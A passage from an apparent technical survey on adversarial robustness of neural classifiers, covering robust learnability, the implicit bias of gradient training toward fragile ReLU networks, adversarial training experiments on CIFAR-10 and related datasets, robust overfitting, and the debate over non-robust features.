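The two definitions agree when the true label never changes within a ball, but otherwise they can differ completely. Suppose inputs are bit strings, the true label is the first bit, and an attacker may flip one bit. The true rule then fails on every input under the constant definition, because flipping the first bit changes its output, but it never fails under the exact definition.

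The exact definition makes learning much harder, because training labels no longer determine the correct answer elsewhere in the ball. If a source's inputs always have equal first and second bits, the rules "copy the first bit" and "copy the second bit" agree on every example, so no amount of data can distinguish them. An attacker who flips the first bit creates an input on which the rules disagree, and any classifier is wrong there under one of them. If both rules are equally likely to be true, the expected robust error is at least one half. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this argument to show that, if the source can be anything, only trivial classes are robustly learnable from a polynomial number of examples. A trivial class contains either one classifier or two that disagree on every input.

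This does not conflict with Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem, which uses the constant definition and compares the learner with the best classifier in the class. In the example with equal bits, every rule that copies a single bit has a robust error of 100% under the constant definition, so any learner does at least as well as the best of them.

Restricting the distribution of inputs helps, but only against weak attackers. Gourdeau and colleagues study rules that return 1 when every bit in some hidden set is 1, with inputs drawn uniformly from all strings of $n$ bits. These rules are robustly learnable under the exact definition if the attacker can flip on the order of $\log n$ bits. If that number grows faster than $\log n$, no polynomial number of examples is enough. Suppose the hidden set has 40 bits. A random string has a 1 in all 40 positions about once in a trillion draws, so a training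 set of a million strings almost certainly has only 0 labels, and a learner can't infer anything about the hidden set from it. But about half of the 40 bits are usually 1 already, so an attacker who can flip 20 bits can set the rest to 1 on 56% of inputs, making the true label 1. A learner that can ask for the label of any string it chooses can find the hidden set exactly, so random examples are insufficient because they lack labels for altered inputs.

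People rarely change their answer when a photograph is altered within the usual radii, so the two definitions nearly coincide and the original image's label is a good guide to the labels of its altered copies. The impossibility result therefore matters little for such images. It matters more at larger radii, or in tasks where changing one detail of the input changes the correct answer.

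## What gradient training converges to

Ordinary training can arrive at a non-robust network even when a robust one of moderate size exists and is easy to construct. The ordinary loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training examples, and many settings of the weights bring it close to zero. A training method usually favours one kind of solution among these, a tendency called its *implicit bias*. For networks with one hidden layer, gradient training favours a fragile solution on certain datasets. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that the trained network is fragile around the training examples, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that it is fragile on new inputs.

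### Small weights instead of large distances

With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the usual losses are the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-yf(x)})$ and the exponential loss $e^{-yf(x)}$. Neither ever reaches zero, so once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can always lower the loss further by making the weights larger. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction (their sizes relative to one another) converges. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any predicted label, so the direction alone determines how robust the network is.

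A theorem by Lyu and Li, which Ji and Telgarsky extended, describes this direction for gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the flow reaches a point where the loss is low enough that every example is classified correctly, the direction of the weights tends to a *KKT point* of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i .$$

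A Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum under constraints, but it may not be the minimum.

For a linear classifier $w\cdot x$, solving this problem also maximises robustness. The distance from an example to the decision boundary is $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|$, which is at least $1/\|w\|$, so the smallest weights guarantee the largest distance. In a ReLU network, solving the problem need not maximise robustness. The solution has small weights, but the distance to the boundary depends on how steeply the output changes as the input moves, and many small weights can add up to a steep slope.

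### A hundred points at right angles

Take 100 training examples in 400 dimensions, where example $i$ has the value 20 in coordinate $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The first 50 have the label $+1$ and the other 50 the label $-1$. At least three simple networks output exactly the right label at every example:

- **One unit per example, with a threshold.** Unit $i$ computes $[0.1x_i-1]_+$, and the network adds it or subtracts it according to the label.
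- **One unit per example, without a threshold.** Unit $i$ computes $[0.05x_i]_+$.
- **One unit per class.** The network computes $[0.05(x_1+\dots+x_{50})]_+-[0.05(x_{51}+\dots+x_{100})]_+$.

The table gives the value of $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ after rescaling the two layers to make it as small as possible, which leaves the outputs unchanged.

| Network | $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ | Smallest $\ell_2$ change that reaches the boundary |
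|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, with a threshold | 100.5 | 10 |
| One unit per example, without a threshold | 5 | 2.8 |
| One unit per class | 0.71 | 2 |

The most robust network has by far the largest weights. Its thresholds keep 99 of the 100 units switched off near any example, so an attacker can affect the output only by moving one coordinate a long way. In the network with one unit per class, every coordinate affects the output. An attacker can subtract 0.2 from each of the first 50 coordinates of a positive example and add 0.2 to each of the next 50. The positive unit then falls from 1 to 0.5, the negative unit rises from 0 to 0.5, and the output is 0. A slightly larger change of this kind flips the label. The same change works on all 50 positive examples, and its reverse works on all 50 negative ones. The network with thresholds still outputs 0.98 after this attack.

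The closest examples with different labels are 28.3 apart, so the robustness ratio is 0.71 for the network with thresholds and 0.14 for the network with a unit per class. Adjusting the second network's weights and biases lowers $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ to 0.67 and makes the network a KKT point, but the distance to the boundary stays at 2.

With $N$ such examples in $d$ dimensions, each of length $\sqrt d$, the distance is $\sqrt{d/N}$ with one unit per class and $\sqrt d/2$ with thresholds. The two distances are equal for four examples, so sharing a unit is a disadvantage only when many examples share it.

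### Fragility on the training set itself

Vardi and colleagues use an example much like this one to motivate a general theorem. It applies to every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point, whatever its width and initial weights, if the training data meet three conditions:

- Every input has length $\sqrt d$.
- Each class contains at least a share $c$ of the $N$ examples.
- The inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. If $q$ is the largest inner product between two of them, ignoring signs, then $N$ is at most $(d+1)/(3(q+1))$.

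There is then a single vector $z$, a positive multiple of $\sum_i y_ix_i$, such that subtracting it from any positive example or adding it to any negative one flips the label. Its length is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2N}} .$$

On the same data, a network with one thresholded unit per example withstands every input perturbation of size up to a constant times $\sqrt d$. The trained network, by contrast, fails under a perturbation of constant size when the inner products stay bounded and the number of examples $N$ grows in proportion to $d$. For random points on the sphere, where the theorem allows $\sqrt d$ examples up to a logarithmic factor, the trained network fails under a perturbation of size about $d^{1/4}$.

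The proof has three steps, given here for a positive example:

1. At a KKT point, the output at every example is exactly $+1$ or $-1$. No example lies deeper inside its class than the constraints require.
2. The KKT conditions make each unit's input weights a weighted sum of training inputs. Because these inputs are nearly perpendicular, the weights of every unit that adds to the output point partly along $\sum_i y_ix_i$. Moving the example in the opposite direction cannot increase what these units contribute.
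3. The same move raises the input to every unit that subtracts from the output. The first part of the move brings any inactive units up to their thresholds, and the rest lowers the output by at least 2, from $+1$ to $-1$ or below.

The vector $z$ depends only on the training data, so it fools every two-layer network that gradient flow could converge to. Similarly, one fixed change can often flip the labels an image network gives to many images, and an attack designed for one image network often works on another.

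The theorem strictly applies only to tiny datasets. Even random points have inner products of about $\sqrt d$, so in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions the third condition allows only about eight of them. Vardi and colleagues therefore trained networks on larger sets of random points with random labels, using 100 to 1,000 dimensions and up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, which is about 32,000 for $d=1{,}000$. Every network memorised its training set. In the larger sets, at least 92% of the examples had outputs within 10% of the smallest one, and a single vector, much shorter than $\sqrt d$, flipped the predictions for all of these examples. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

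These networks memorise random labels but misclassify inputs very close to their own training points, although robust networks of sufficient width exist. The widest networks have enough units to be robust, so a shortage of units cannot explain their failure. The experiments support the theorem's conclusion well beyond the cases it formally covers, but only for inputs without any structure.

### Accurate on new inputs and still fragile

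Frei and colleagues replace the separate points with $K$ clusters. Each cluster has a label and a centre of length $\sqrt d$, and its inputs are the centre plus Gaussian noise. The centres are nearly perpendicular. The training set needs about $K$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, because a learner has to see every cluster at least once. The training set can contain far more examples than there are dimensions, which the theorem about separate points does not allow.

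Frei and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the training set, every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. This holds even when the network has far more parameters than training examples, so the implicit bias prevents harmful overfitting. But if each class has a constant share of the clusters, a single vector of length order $\sqrt{d/K}$ flips the predicted label of almost every new input. A network with one thresholded unit per cluster is equally accurate and withstands changes of length up to $\sqrt d/8$.

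The fragile networks behave like the linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. This classifier is accurate because a new input has a large component along its own centre and almost none along the others. It is fragile because an attacker can move the input a little along all $K$ centres at once, and these small effects add up.

If the noise keeps each cluster within a distance of about 1 from its centre, a nearest-neighbour rule and the trained network both classify new inputs correctly, but only the nearest-neighbour rule withstands input changes of order $\sqrt d$. So the training data contain enough information for a robust classifier, but gradient flow does not produce one. The trained network remains fragile however wide it is, whereas the law of robustness concerns networks too small to be smooth.

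The exact conditions are again restrictive at realistic sizes. In 3,072 dimensions with perpendicular centres, they allow at most nine clusters at a noise level of $1/\sqrt d$ per coordinate and none at a noise level of 1.

*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion without following the course of training. It considers two-layer networks with bounded weights that minimise the ordinary loss. Suppose networks of some width can fit the original examples with a wide margin, but cannot do so once the dataset also includes a slightly altered copy of each example. Then wider networks that minimise the ordinary loss still have limited robust accuracy on new inputs. This limit is informative only if the margin is much larger without the altered copies than with them, and the training set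 is large.

### Averaging features or separating them

The theorems about KKT points prove that the trained network is fragile but do not determine which function it computes. Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that, with very small initial weights, the trained network is close to the network with one unit per class. Its hidden units would point towards the average of the positive cluster centres or the average of the negative ones, rather than towards any single cluster.

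Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Feature Averaging* for perpendicular centres and a fixed second layer. Their result holds for ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps. Over a very long stretch of training, the network classifies almost every new input correctly, but an attack of length order $\sqrt{d/K}$ reduces its accuracy to nearly zero. The proof needs $d$ to be at least of order $K^{10}$, which for ten clusters would mean about ten billion dimensions. In a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the hidden units still averaged the centres.

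If the training labels are more detailed and name the cluster instead of the class, gradient descent on a similar network finds units that each follow a single cluster centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities for each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands input changes of order $\sqrt d$. The labels alone do not guarantee robustness, because Li and colleagues also construct a network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly and is still fragile. In this case, the implicit bias of gradient descent helps by steering training away from that network.

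They also divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained a standard image network on either the two group labels or all ten class labels. The networks trained on ten labels were more robust to PGD on test images when classifying the two groups. The same was true for odd and even digits on MNIST. This fits the averaging account, though ten labels carry more information than two and could help for other reasons. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks train on all ten labels and are still fragile. If averaging is the cause there, it must combine features within a class, such as those of different dog breeds or poses.

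Min and Vidal found that a different activation function can make the same kind of training robust. Their units compute

$$\frac{[w\cdot x]_+^{\,a}}{\|w\|^{a-1}} ,$$

which is the ordinary ReLU when $a=1$. For an input of length 1, this equals the ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{a-1}$ of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. A larger $a$ therefore weakens a unit's response to inputs that it does not point towards.

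To see how this affects training, take two positive clusters with perpendicular centres, and a unit that adds to the output and points 37° away from the first centre and 53° away from the second. The cosines are 0.8 and 0.6. Early in training, while the weights are still tiny, the gradient turns the unit towards a sum of the two centres, with each centre weighted by its cosine to the power $a-1$:

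| $a$ | Weights of the two centres | Angle of the pull from the first centre | Effect on the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 45° | turns towards the average |
| 2 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 37° | does not turn |
| 3 | 0.64 and 0.36 | 29° | turns towards the first centre |

With $a=3$, the pull towards the first centre grows as the unit's weight vector turns towards it, so the unit ends up aligned with one cluster's centre. With $K$ clusters whose centres have length 1, a network that averages the centres fails when an input is moved by about $1/\sqrt K$, and one that separates them fails at about $\sqrt2/2$. For 20 clusters, these distances are 0.22 and 0.71.

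In 2024 this was partly a conjecture, supported by experiments. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, then proved that gradient flow finds a nearly optimal robust classifier without training on adversarial examples when $a$ is greater than 2. The proof assumes tight clusters, equal numbers of examples from each, very small initial weights and a squared loss. They also show that no classifier can stay accurate under attacks of length $\sqrt2/2$, half the distance between two centres, so the network's robust radius is almost the largest possible.

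Whether gradient training on clean data produces a fragile network therefore depends on the combination of data, labels and activation function. In Min and Vidal's 2024 experiments, the modified activation also made two-layer networks more robust on real data, both at telling odd MNIST digits from even ones and at classifying photographs from features that a larger network had extracted. But the units in the MNIST networks did not learn individual digits, so the mechanism in the theorem cannot fully explain the improvement on that task.

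### Networks that are fragile before training

A classifier can also be fragile before training. For a linear classifier with random weights of typical size $1/\sqrt d$, the slope is about 1 and the output at an input $x$ is typically about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. Changing $x$ by about that length is therefore enough to reverse the output's sign. In 3,072 dimensions, this is about 1.8% of the input's length.

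Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that many random ReLU networks with several fully connected layers are about as fragile as this, and later work removed most of their restrictions on width. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends the result to convolutional networks, which most image experiments use. For any fixed input with values between $-1$ and 1, a single gradient step of bounded length reverses the output's sign with probability at least 95% over the random weights. If most of the input's values are not close to zero, the step's length is again of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$.

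The proof shows that the output is not too large, that its slope at the input is not too small, and that the slope hardly changes within a short distance. A short step downhill must then take the output through zero. The argument requires a fixed number of layers, widths that do not increase too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU but includes smooth versions of it.

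An untrained network has not yet learned any correct answers, so these results concern the stability of its output, not its accuracy. They suggest that networks normally start out fragile and that training would have to remove this fragility. For inputs of length $\sqrt d$, a random network fails at a distance of order 1, and so does the trained network in Vardi and colleagues' theorem when $N$ is proportional to $d$. Training on such data therefore leaves the network as fragile as it began, up to constant factors.

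The theorem about KKT points applies from any starting weights, as long as the flow reaches a low loss, so the random starting weights do not cause that final fragility. Even a network that began as a robust classifier would eventually lose most of its robustness.

### From the theorems to ordinary training

"Eventually" can be a very long time. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two ReLU units and one input, $[w_1x+b_1]_+-[w_2x+b_2]_+$. Its training examples are $-1$, with a negative label, and $1$, with a positive one. The most robust boundary is at 0, and here gradient descent does converge to it, so a preference for small weights is not always harmful. Late in training the boundary lies at

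$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the initial weights, and the denominator grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps $t$. If the constant and the step size are both 1, the boundary is about 0.14 away from its best position after a thousand steps, 0.07 after a million and 0.04 after a trillion. Halving this distance requires squaring the number of steps.

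Smorodinsky and colleagues conclude that a robust limit gives little assurance that practical training will produce a robust network. Slow convergence also weakens the argument that networks are fragile because their limits are fragile, since an ordinary training run may stop long before it nears its limit. To get close to a KKT point, Vardi and colleagues had to raise the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. The feature-averaging result is more relevant to ordinary training in this respect, because it holds after a finite number of steps.

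The optimiser matters too. Gradient flow approaches KKT points of a problem that measures the size of the weights by their Euclidean length. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) analyses two popular optimisers through margins that depend on the norm used for the weights. A different norm can favour a different network, which could be more or less robust.

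Nearly all the proofs of fragility after training concern networks with one hidden layer. The theorem about KKT points also covers some deeper networks, but nobody has shown that their KKT points are fragile in the same way. In a test with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, Min and Vidal found that a four-layer ReLU network and a network with the smooth activation function tanh were both far less robust than the best possible classifier, so depth alone does not ensure robustness on clustered data. In their 2024 experiments, the features that a large trained network extracted from photographs did cluster by class, but the theorems assume clusters in the inputs that the attacker changes, which are the pixels.

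Adversarial training falls outside these theorems because it minimises a different loss. In the example with 100 points, if an attacker can change each input by up to 5 in $\ell_2$ norm, the network with one unit per class misclassifies some altered copy of every training example, and larger weights only increase its adversarial loss. The network with one thresholded unit per example classifies every altered copy correctly, and larger weights bring its adversarial loss towards zero. The adversarial loss therefore rules out the solution that ordinary training favours, but does not guarantee that gradient descent will find a robust one.

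## Experiments on fitting training sets robustly

Theory does not settle whether adversarial training fits real images robustly. The direct evidence comes from experiments on both robust memorisation and robust generalisation, most of them on CIFAR-10 and from 2018 to 2022.

### Two losses and an almost complete fit

PGD training minimises the worst loss that the attack can find around each training image. TRADES, a method from 2019, splits the task into two terms:

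$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^N\Big\{L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\mu}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i')\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predicted class probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. The second term is therefore large when a small change to the image changes the network's output, and it does not involve the label. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

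Dong and colleagues compared the methods on a residual network called WRN-28-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8 brightness steps (8/255) and a ten-step PGD attack. With true labels, both methods reached almost 100% accuracy on attacked training images. Dong and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a random label for every training image. The table shows their results for TRADES with $\beta=6$. "Regularised" means they also cropped and flipped the images at random and penalised large weights.

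| Labels | Training images | Attacked training images | Test images | Attacked test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 99.7% | 99.7% | 77.5% | 37.5% |
| True, regularised | 99.5% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 49.2% |
| Random | 99.8% | 99.6% | 9.8% | 0.2% |
| Random, regularised | 99.3% | 69.6% | 9.7% | 0.2% |

With true labels and no regularisation, the attack succeeded on about 175 of the 50,000 training images and on well over half of the test images. Schmidt and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2018 with PGD training on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, PGD training gave about 90% robust test accuracy, close to the robust training accuracy, so adversarial training does not always produce a large gap between the two.

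### Robust overfitting

Getting closer to a complete robust fit can make a network less robust on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes over the data and cut the learning rate tenfold after 100 and 150 passes. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and then fell to 48.6%, while the robust training loss kept falling. Over the same period, accuracy on unaltered test images rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%. They named the effect *robust overfitting* and found it on every dataset they tried:

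| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best robust test accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |

CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes. Rice and colleagues used the test images to pick the best moment, which makes the results in the middle column look slightly better than they should. The bias seems small, because a smaller network's robust test error was 46.7% when they chose the moment this way and 46.9% when they used 1,000 held-out training images instead.

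For ImageNet, unlike the other datasets, Rice and colleagues took two networks that another group had already trained adversarially and continued the training at a low learning rate. Robust test accuracy fell from a best of 37.3% to 14.5% for $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255, and from 37.0% to 5.2% for $\ell_2$ changes. They give three different values for the $\ell_2$ radius, of which 3 fits best with their attack's step size of 0.5. The falls are much larger than on the smaller datasets, but the results also fluctuated a lot, and accuracy on unaltered test images dropped too, from 63.0% to 49.5% in the $\ell_\infty$ case. General damage from the extra training could therefore account for part of the fall. These figures are for test images, so they cannot be used to determine whether either network had robustly memorised ImageNet's training set.

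Researchers disagree about why a closer fit should reduce robust test accuracy. Dong and colleagues blame hard training examples, such as images that are difficult to recognise or lie near another class. They argue that at a radius of 8 brightness steps, a fully confident label is wrong for some altered copies of these images, and that memorising it harms the network. Two networks trained from different random starting weights largely agreed on which examples were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty seems to come from the images. Robust overfitting also disappeared at small radii. Penalising predictions that strayed from the running average of the network's own predictions raised a smaller network's robust test accuracy at the end of training from 44.9% to 54.8%.

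Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, tested this by leaving examples out. Robust overfitting persisted when they removed examples with a large adversarial loss, and stopped when they removed examples with a small loss. Most of the harm came from examples whose loss had become small only after the learning rate was cut. This is direct evidence that the hard examples alone are not to blame. However, both groups' remedies keep the network from fitting its training examples ever more confidently, so their results agree that the last stage of fitting causes robust overfitting.

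### Random labels and the failure of direct training

True labels make robust memorisation easier, because images of the same class resemble one another and may share a region. Random labels remove this advantage, so Dong and colleagues' experiment, which used TRADES to train a network on random labels, is the most demanding test of what an ordinary image network can represent. The network kept the assigned label on 99.6% of attacked training images.

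The same network classified about a tenth of test images correctly, no better than chance, and the attack overturned nearly all of those correct answers. Much like the sum of narrow tents in Yu, Gao and Zhang's construction, it was stable around the training points but gave no useful predictions for other inputs.

Regularisation appears to weaken this ability, although Dong and colleagues describe its effect as insignificant. In their experiments, cropping and flipping together with a penalty on large weights reduced robust training accuracy on random labels from 99.6% to 69.6%. With true labels, the same regularisation reduced it by only about two percentage points. One reason may be that random crops and flips give the network many more versions of each image to fit.

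PGD training failed completely on random labels at the same radius. It kept failing when Dong and colleagues

- used much larger networks, WRN-34-20 and WRN-70-16;
- replaced the ten-step attack with a single step;
- changed the optimiser, the learning rate and its schedule.

It succeeded at a radius of 1 brightness step and failed at 2 or more. The contrast with TRADES also appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other network designs, and for $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1.0. On SVHN, TRADES converged but stayed below 100%.

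What made PGD training work was a gradual start. Dong and colleagues minimised

$$(1-\gamma)\,L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\gamma\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\mu}L\big(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i\big)$$

and raised $\gamma$ slowly from 0 to 1. The network thus began with ordinary training and finished with exactly the PGD loss. This time it converged on random labels. The network, the data and the final loss were the same as in the failed runs, so suitable weights had been available all along and direct training had not reached them. A failed PGD run is therefore poor evidence that a network is too small.

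### Gradients that jump

Dong and colleagues' explanation for the failure is that the gradient of the PGD loss is unstable. Write $J(\theta)$ for the worst loss around one training image $x$, and suppose that moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the ordinary loss's gradient with respect to the weights by at most $Kr$. Then for any two settings of the weights,

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\|\ \le\ \|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\|+2\mu K ,$$

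where $L$ is the loss at the unaltered image. The extra term arises because the worst point lies up to $\mu$ away from $x$, and it can be a different point for each setting of the weights. If two points on opposite sides of the ball have almost the same loss, a tiny update can make the attack switch from one to the other, and the gradient then jumps. As the two settings approach each other, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero, but $2\mu K$ stays.

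The inequality is only an upper limit, which allows jumps in the gradient but doesn't prove that they happen, so the measurements matter more. When Dong and colleagues moved the starting weights slightly in a random direction, the gradient of the PGD loss changed abruptly, while the gradients of the TRADES loss and the ordinary loss changed more smoothly. Under PGD training, the gradients for the same data also pointed in less similar directions from one pass to the next.

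TRADES avoids the problem early on because its first term dominates. During roughly the first 25 passes, the network learned the random labels of the unaltered images but made no progress on attacked ones. The second term then grew in importance, and the network became stable around points it had already memorised. The success of the gradual start supports this account, but starting with an easier task might help for reasons unrelated to unstable gradients.

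At large radii, a simpler obstacle is that the balls around training images from different classes can overlap. Dong and colleagues found that neither method came near 100% robust training accuracy at 32 brightness steps, even with true labels, and they again suspected the gradients. But the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, so at 32 steps (0.125) the robustness ratio is about 1.18. At least one pair of balls then overlaps, and no classifier can robustly memorise the whole set. At 16 steps the ratio is 0.59, though it may be higher with random labels, and TRADES still fitted random labels. If only a few pairs overlap at 32 steps, the ratio cannot explain the whole shortfall.

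The usual estimate of a network's smoothness does not explain which networks are robust on new images. Dong and colleagues multiplied the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input, then adjusted for the size of the network's outputs. Some networks trained on random labels scored lower, meaning smoother, than networks trained on true labels, even though they had a much larger gap between robust training and test accuracy. The product can greatly overstate a network's Lipschitz constant, so the result is stronger evidence against the estimate than against smoothness itself.

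### 36 million parameters and 154 million pixel values

WRN-28-10 has about 36.5 million parameters, or 730 per CIFAR-10 training image. The training set has 50,000 images with 3,072 pixel values each, so $Nd$ is about 154 million. The network fitted random labels robustly, as measured by PGD, with about a quarter of the $Nd$ parameters that the law of robustness associates with a smooth fit.

Yu, Gao and Zhang's worst-case construction, which is guaranteed to work for the same radius, has 1.84 billion non-zero parameters, about 50 times as many. If the PGD figures are roughly right, CIFAR-10's images can be fitted robustly with far fewer, even with random labels.

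It is no counterexample to the law of robustness, for several reasons:

- The law limits the Lipschitz constant, which robust memorisation does not require to be small.
- The predicted cost of having too few parameters is mild here. The formula $\sqrt{Nd/p}$ gives about 2, compared with 1 for a network with $Nd$ parameters, and the constants in front are unknown.
- The relevant $d$ is probably far below the number of pixels. If the images' effective dimension is under 730, the network has more than $Nd$ parameters in the sense that matters.
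- At 32 bits per weight, the network holds about 1.2 billion bits, several times the order of $Nd$ bits that robust memorisation takes in theory at a fixed ratio.

The experiment also does not establish the smallest network that can fit the random labels under TRADES. DenseNet-121, which is smaller, fitted them too, though it needed more training. Because these fits were useless on test images, they do not indicate how large a network must be to generalise robustly.

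### How much one attack can miss

Dong and colleagues measured all their training figures with a ten-step PGD attack, so the 99.6% is only an upper bound on robust training accuracy. The networks had also trained against a very similar attack, which is when such a bound is least trustworthy.

An extreme case is *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network trained against a single-step attack learns to defeat that attack but remains vulnerable to a stronger attack on the same training images. Rice and colleagues encountered this on CIFAR-10 with the recommended step size of 10/255 and had to reduce it to 7/255. They distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting, in which the network does get better on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images.

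Stronger attacks usually cause somewhat more errors in networks trained with ten PGD steps. Dong and colleagues applied several to test images, including AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The table gives robust test accuracy for a smaller residual network, ResNet-18, at the point in training where it did best.

| Dataset and training | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | AutoAttack |
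|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 52.6% | 51.2% | 47.7% |
| SVHN, PGD training | 54.5% | 52.2% | 46.6% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 59.5% | 52.8% | 40.4% |

In the last row, the short attack missed errors on 19% of all test images. If it missed errors on a similar share of training images, the 99.6% would fall to about 80%, which would still be a remarkable fit to random labels but no longer a nearly complete one. Training images may behave differently, since the network has fitted each of them individually.

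The upper bound becomes a guarantee only with a proof that no change within the radius causes an error. Exact proofs are intractable in the worst case. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. As Rice and colleagues noted in 2020, such methods do not always scale to large convolutional networks, and the faster ones give looser guarantees. A poor certified score on training images could mean that the network is fragile or that the proof method is too weak. Without a tight certificate, the claim that image networks can robustly memorise random labels rests on the failure of attacks to find errors.

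### Training on images with the wrong labels

Robust fits seem achievable, but ordinary training produces fragile ones on real photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that this happens because photographs contain patterns that predict the label well on new images but that a small change can reverse. They call any function $g$ of the input a feature. For two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if $yg(x)$ is positive on average, and non-robust if this stops being true once an attacker can alter $x$. The sum of weakly predictive coordinates in Nakkiran's example is both useful and non-robust. The ordinary loss rewards a useful feature whether or not it is robust.

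Their main experiment trains a network on nothing but such features, and concerns accuracy on new inputs:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Take each training image, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say "cat".
3. Change the image slightly so that the network answers "cat". It still looks like a dog.
4. Label it "cat", and train a new network from scratch on the images altered and relabelled in this way.
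5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered test images with their true labels.

In one version the target class is random. In the other it follows a fixed rule, so that every dog becomes a cat, for instance. A network that learned from the visible content in the second version would call real dogs cats and get almost every test image wrong. These are the test accuracies:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
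|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered and relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered and relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10%, so the small changes must have contained something that also helps to identify real cats. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%. This reproduced the effect, though the figure for the fixed rule is ten points lower than in the original experiment.

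Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, building images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some robustness, so fragility depends partly on the data and not only on the training method. But the gain is limited. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained this way scored 42.2% under attack at 3 brightness steps, against 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 8 steps it scored 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training.

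If this account is right, a network that relies on such patterns will be fragile around its training images as well as new ones. But the account cannot fully explain why networks fail to memorise robustly, because Vardi and colleagues' networks were fragile around random points with random labels, where there is no predictive pattern.

### Replies, from 2019 to 2026

One early objection was that the altered images might contain faint traces of the target class's visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version. The fixed-rule version is less open to this objection because its visible features point strongly to a wrong class.

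Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit flaws in one network. These examples fool that network but not others trained the same way, and a new network trained on the relabelled images learns nothing useful from them. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this, with test accuracies of 11.3% for random targets and 7.8% for the fixed rule. Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragility can have other sources, but maintain that fragile but useful patterns are enough to cause it.

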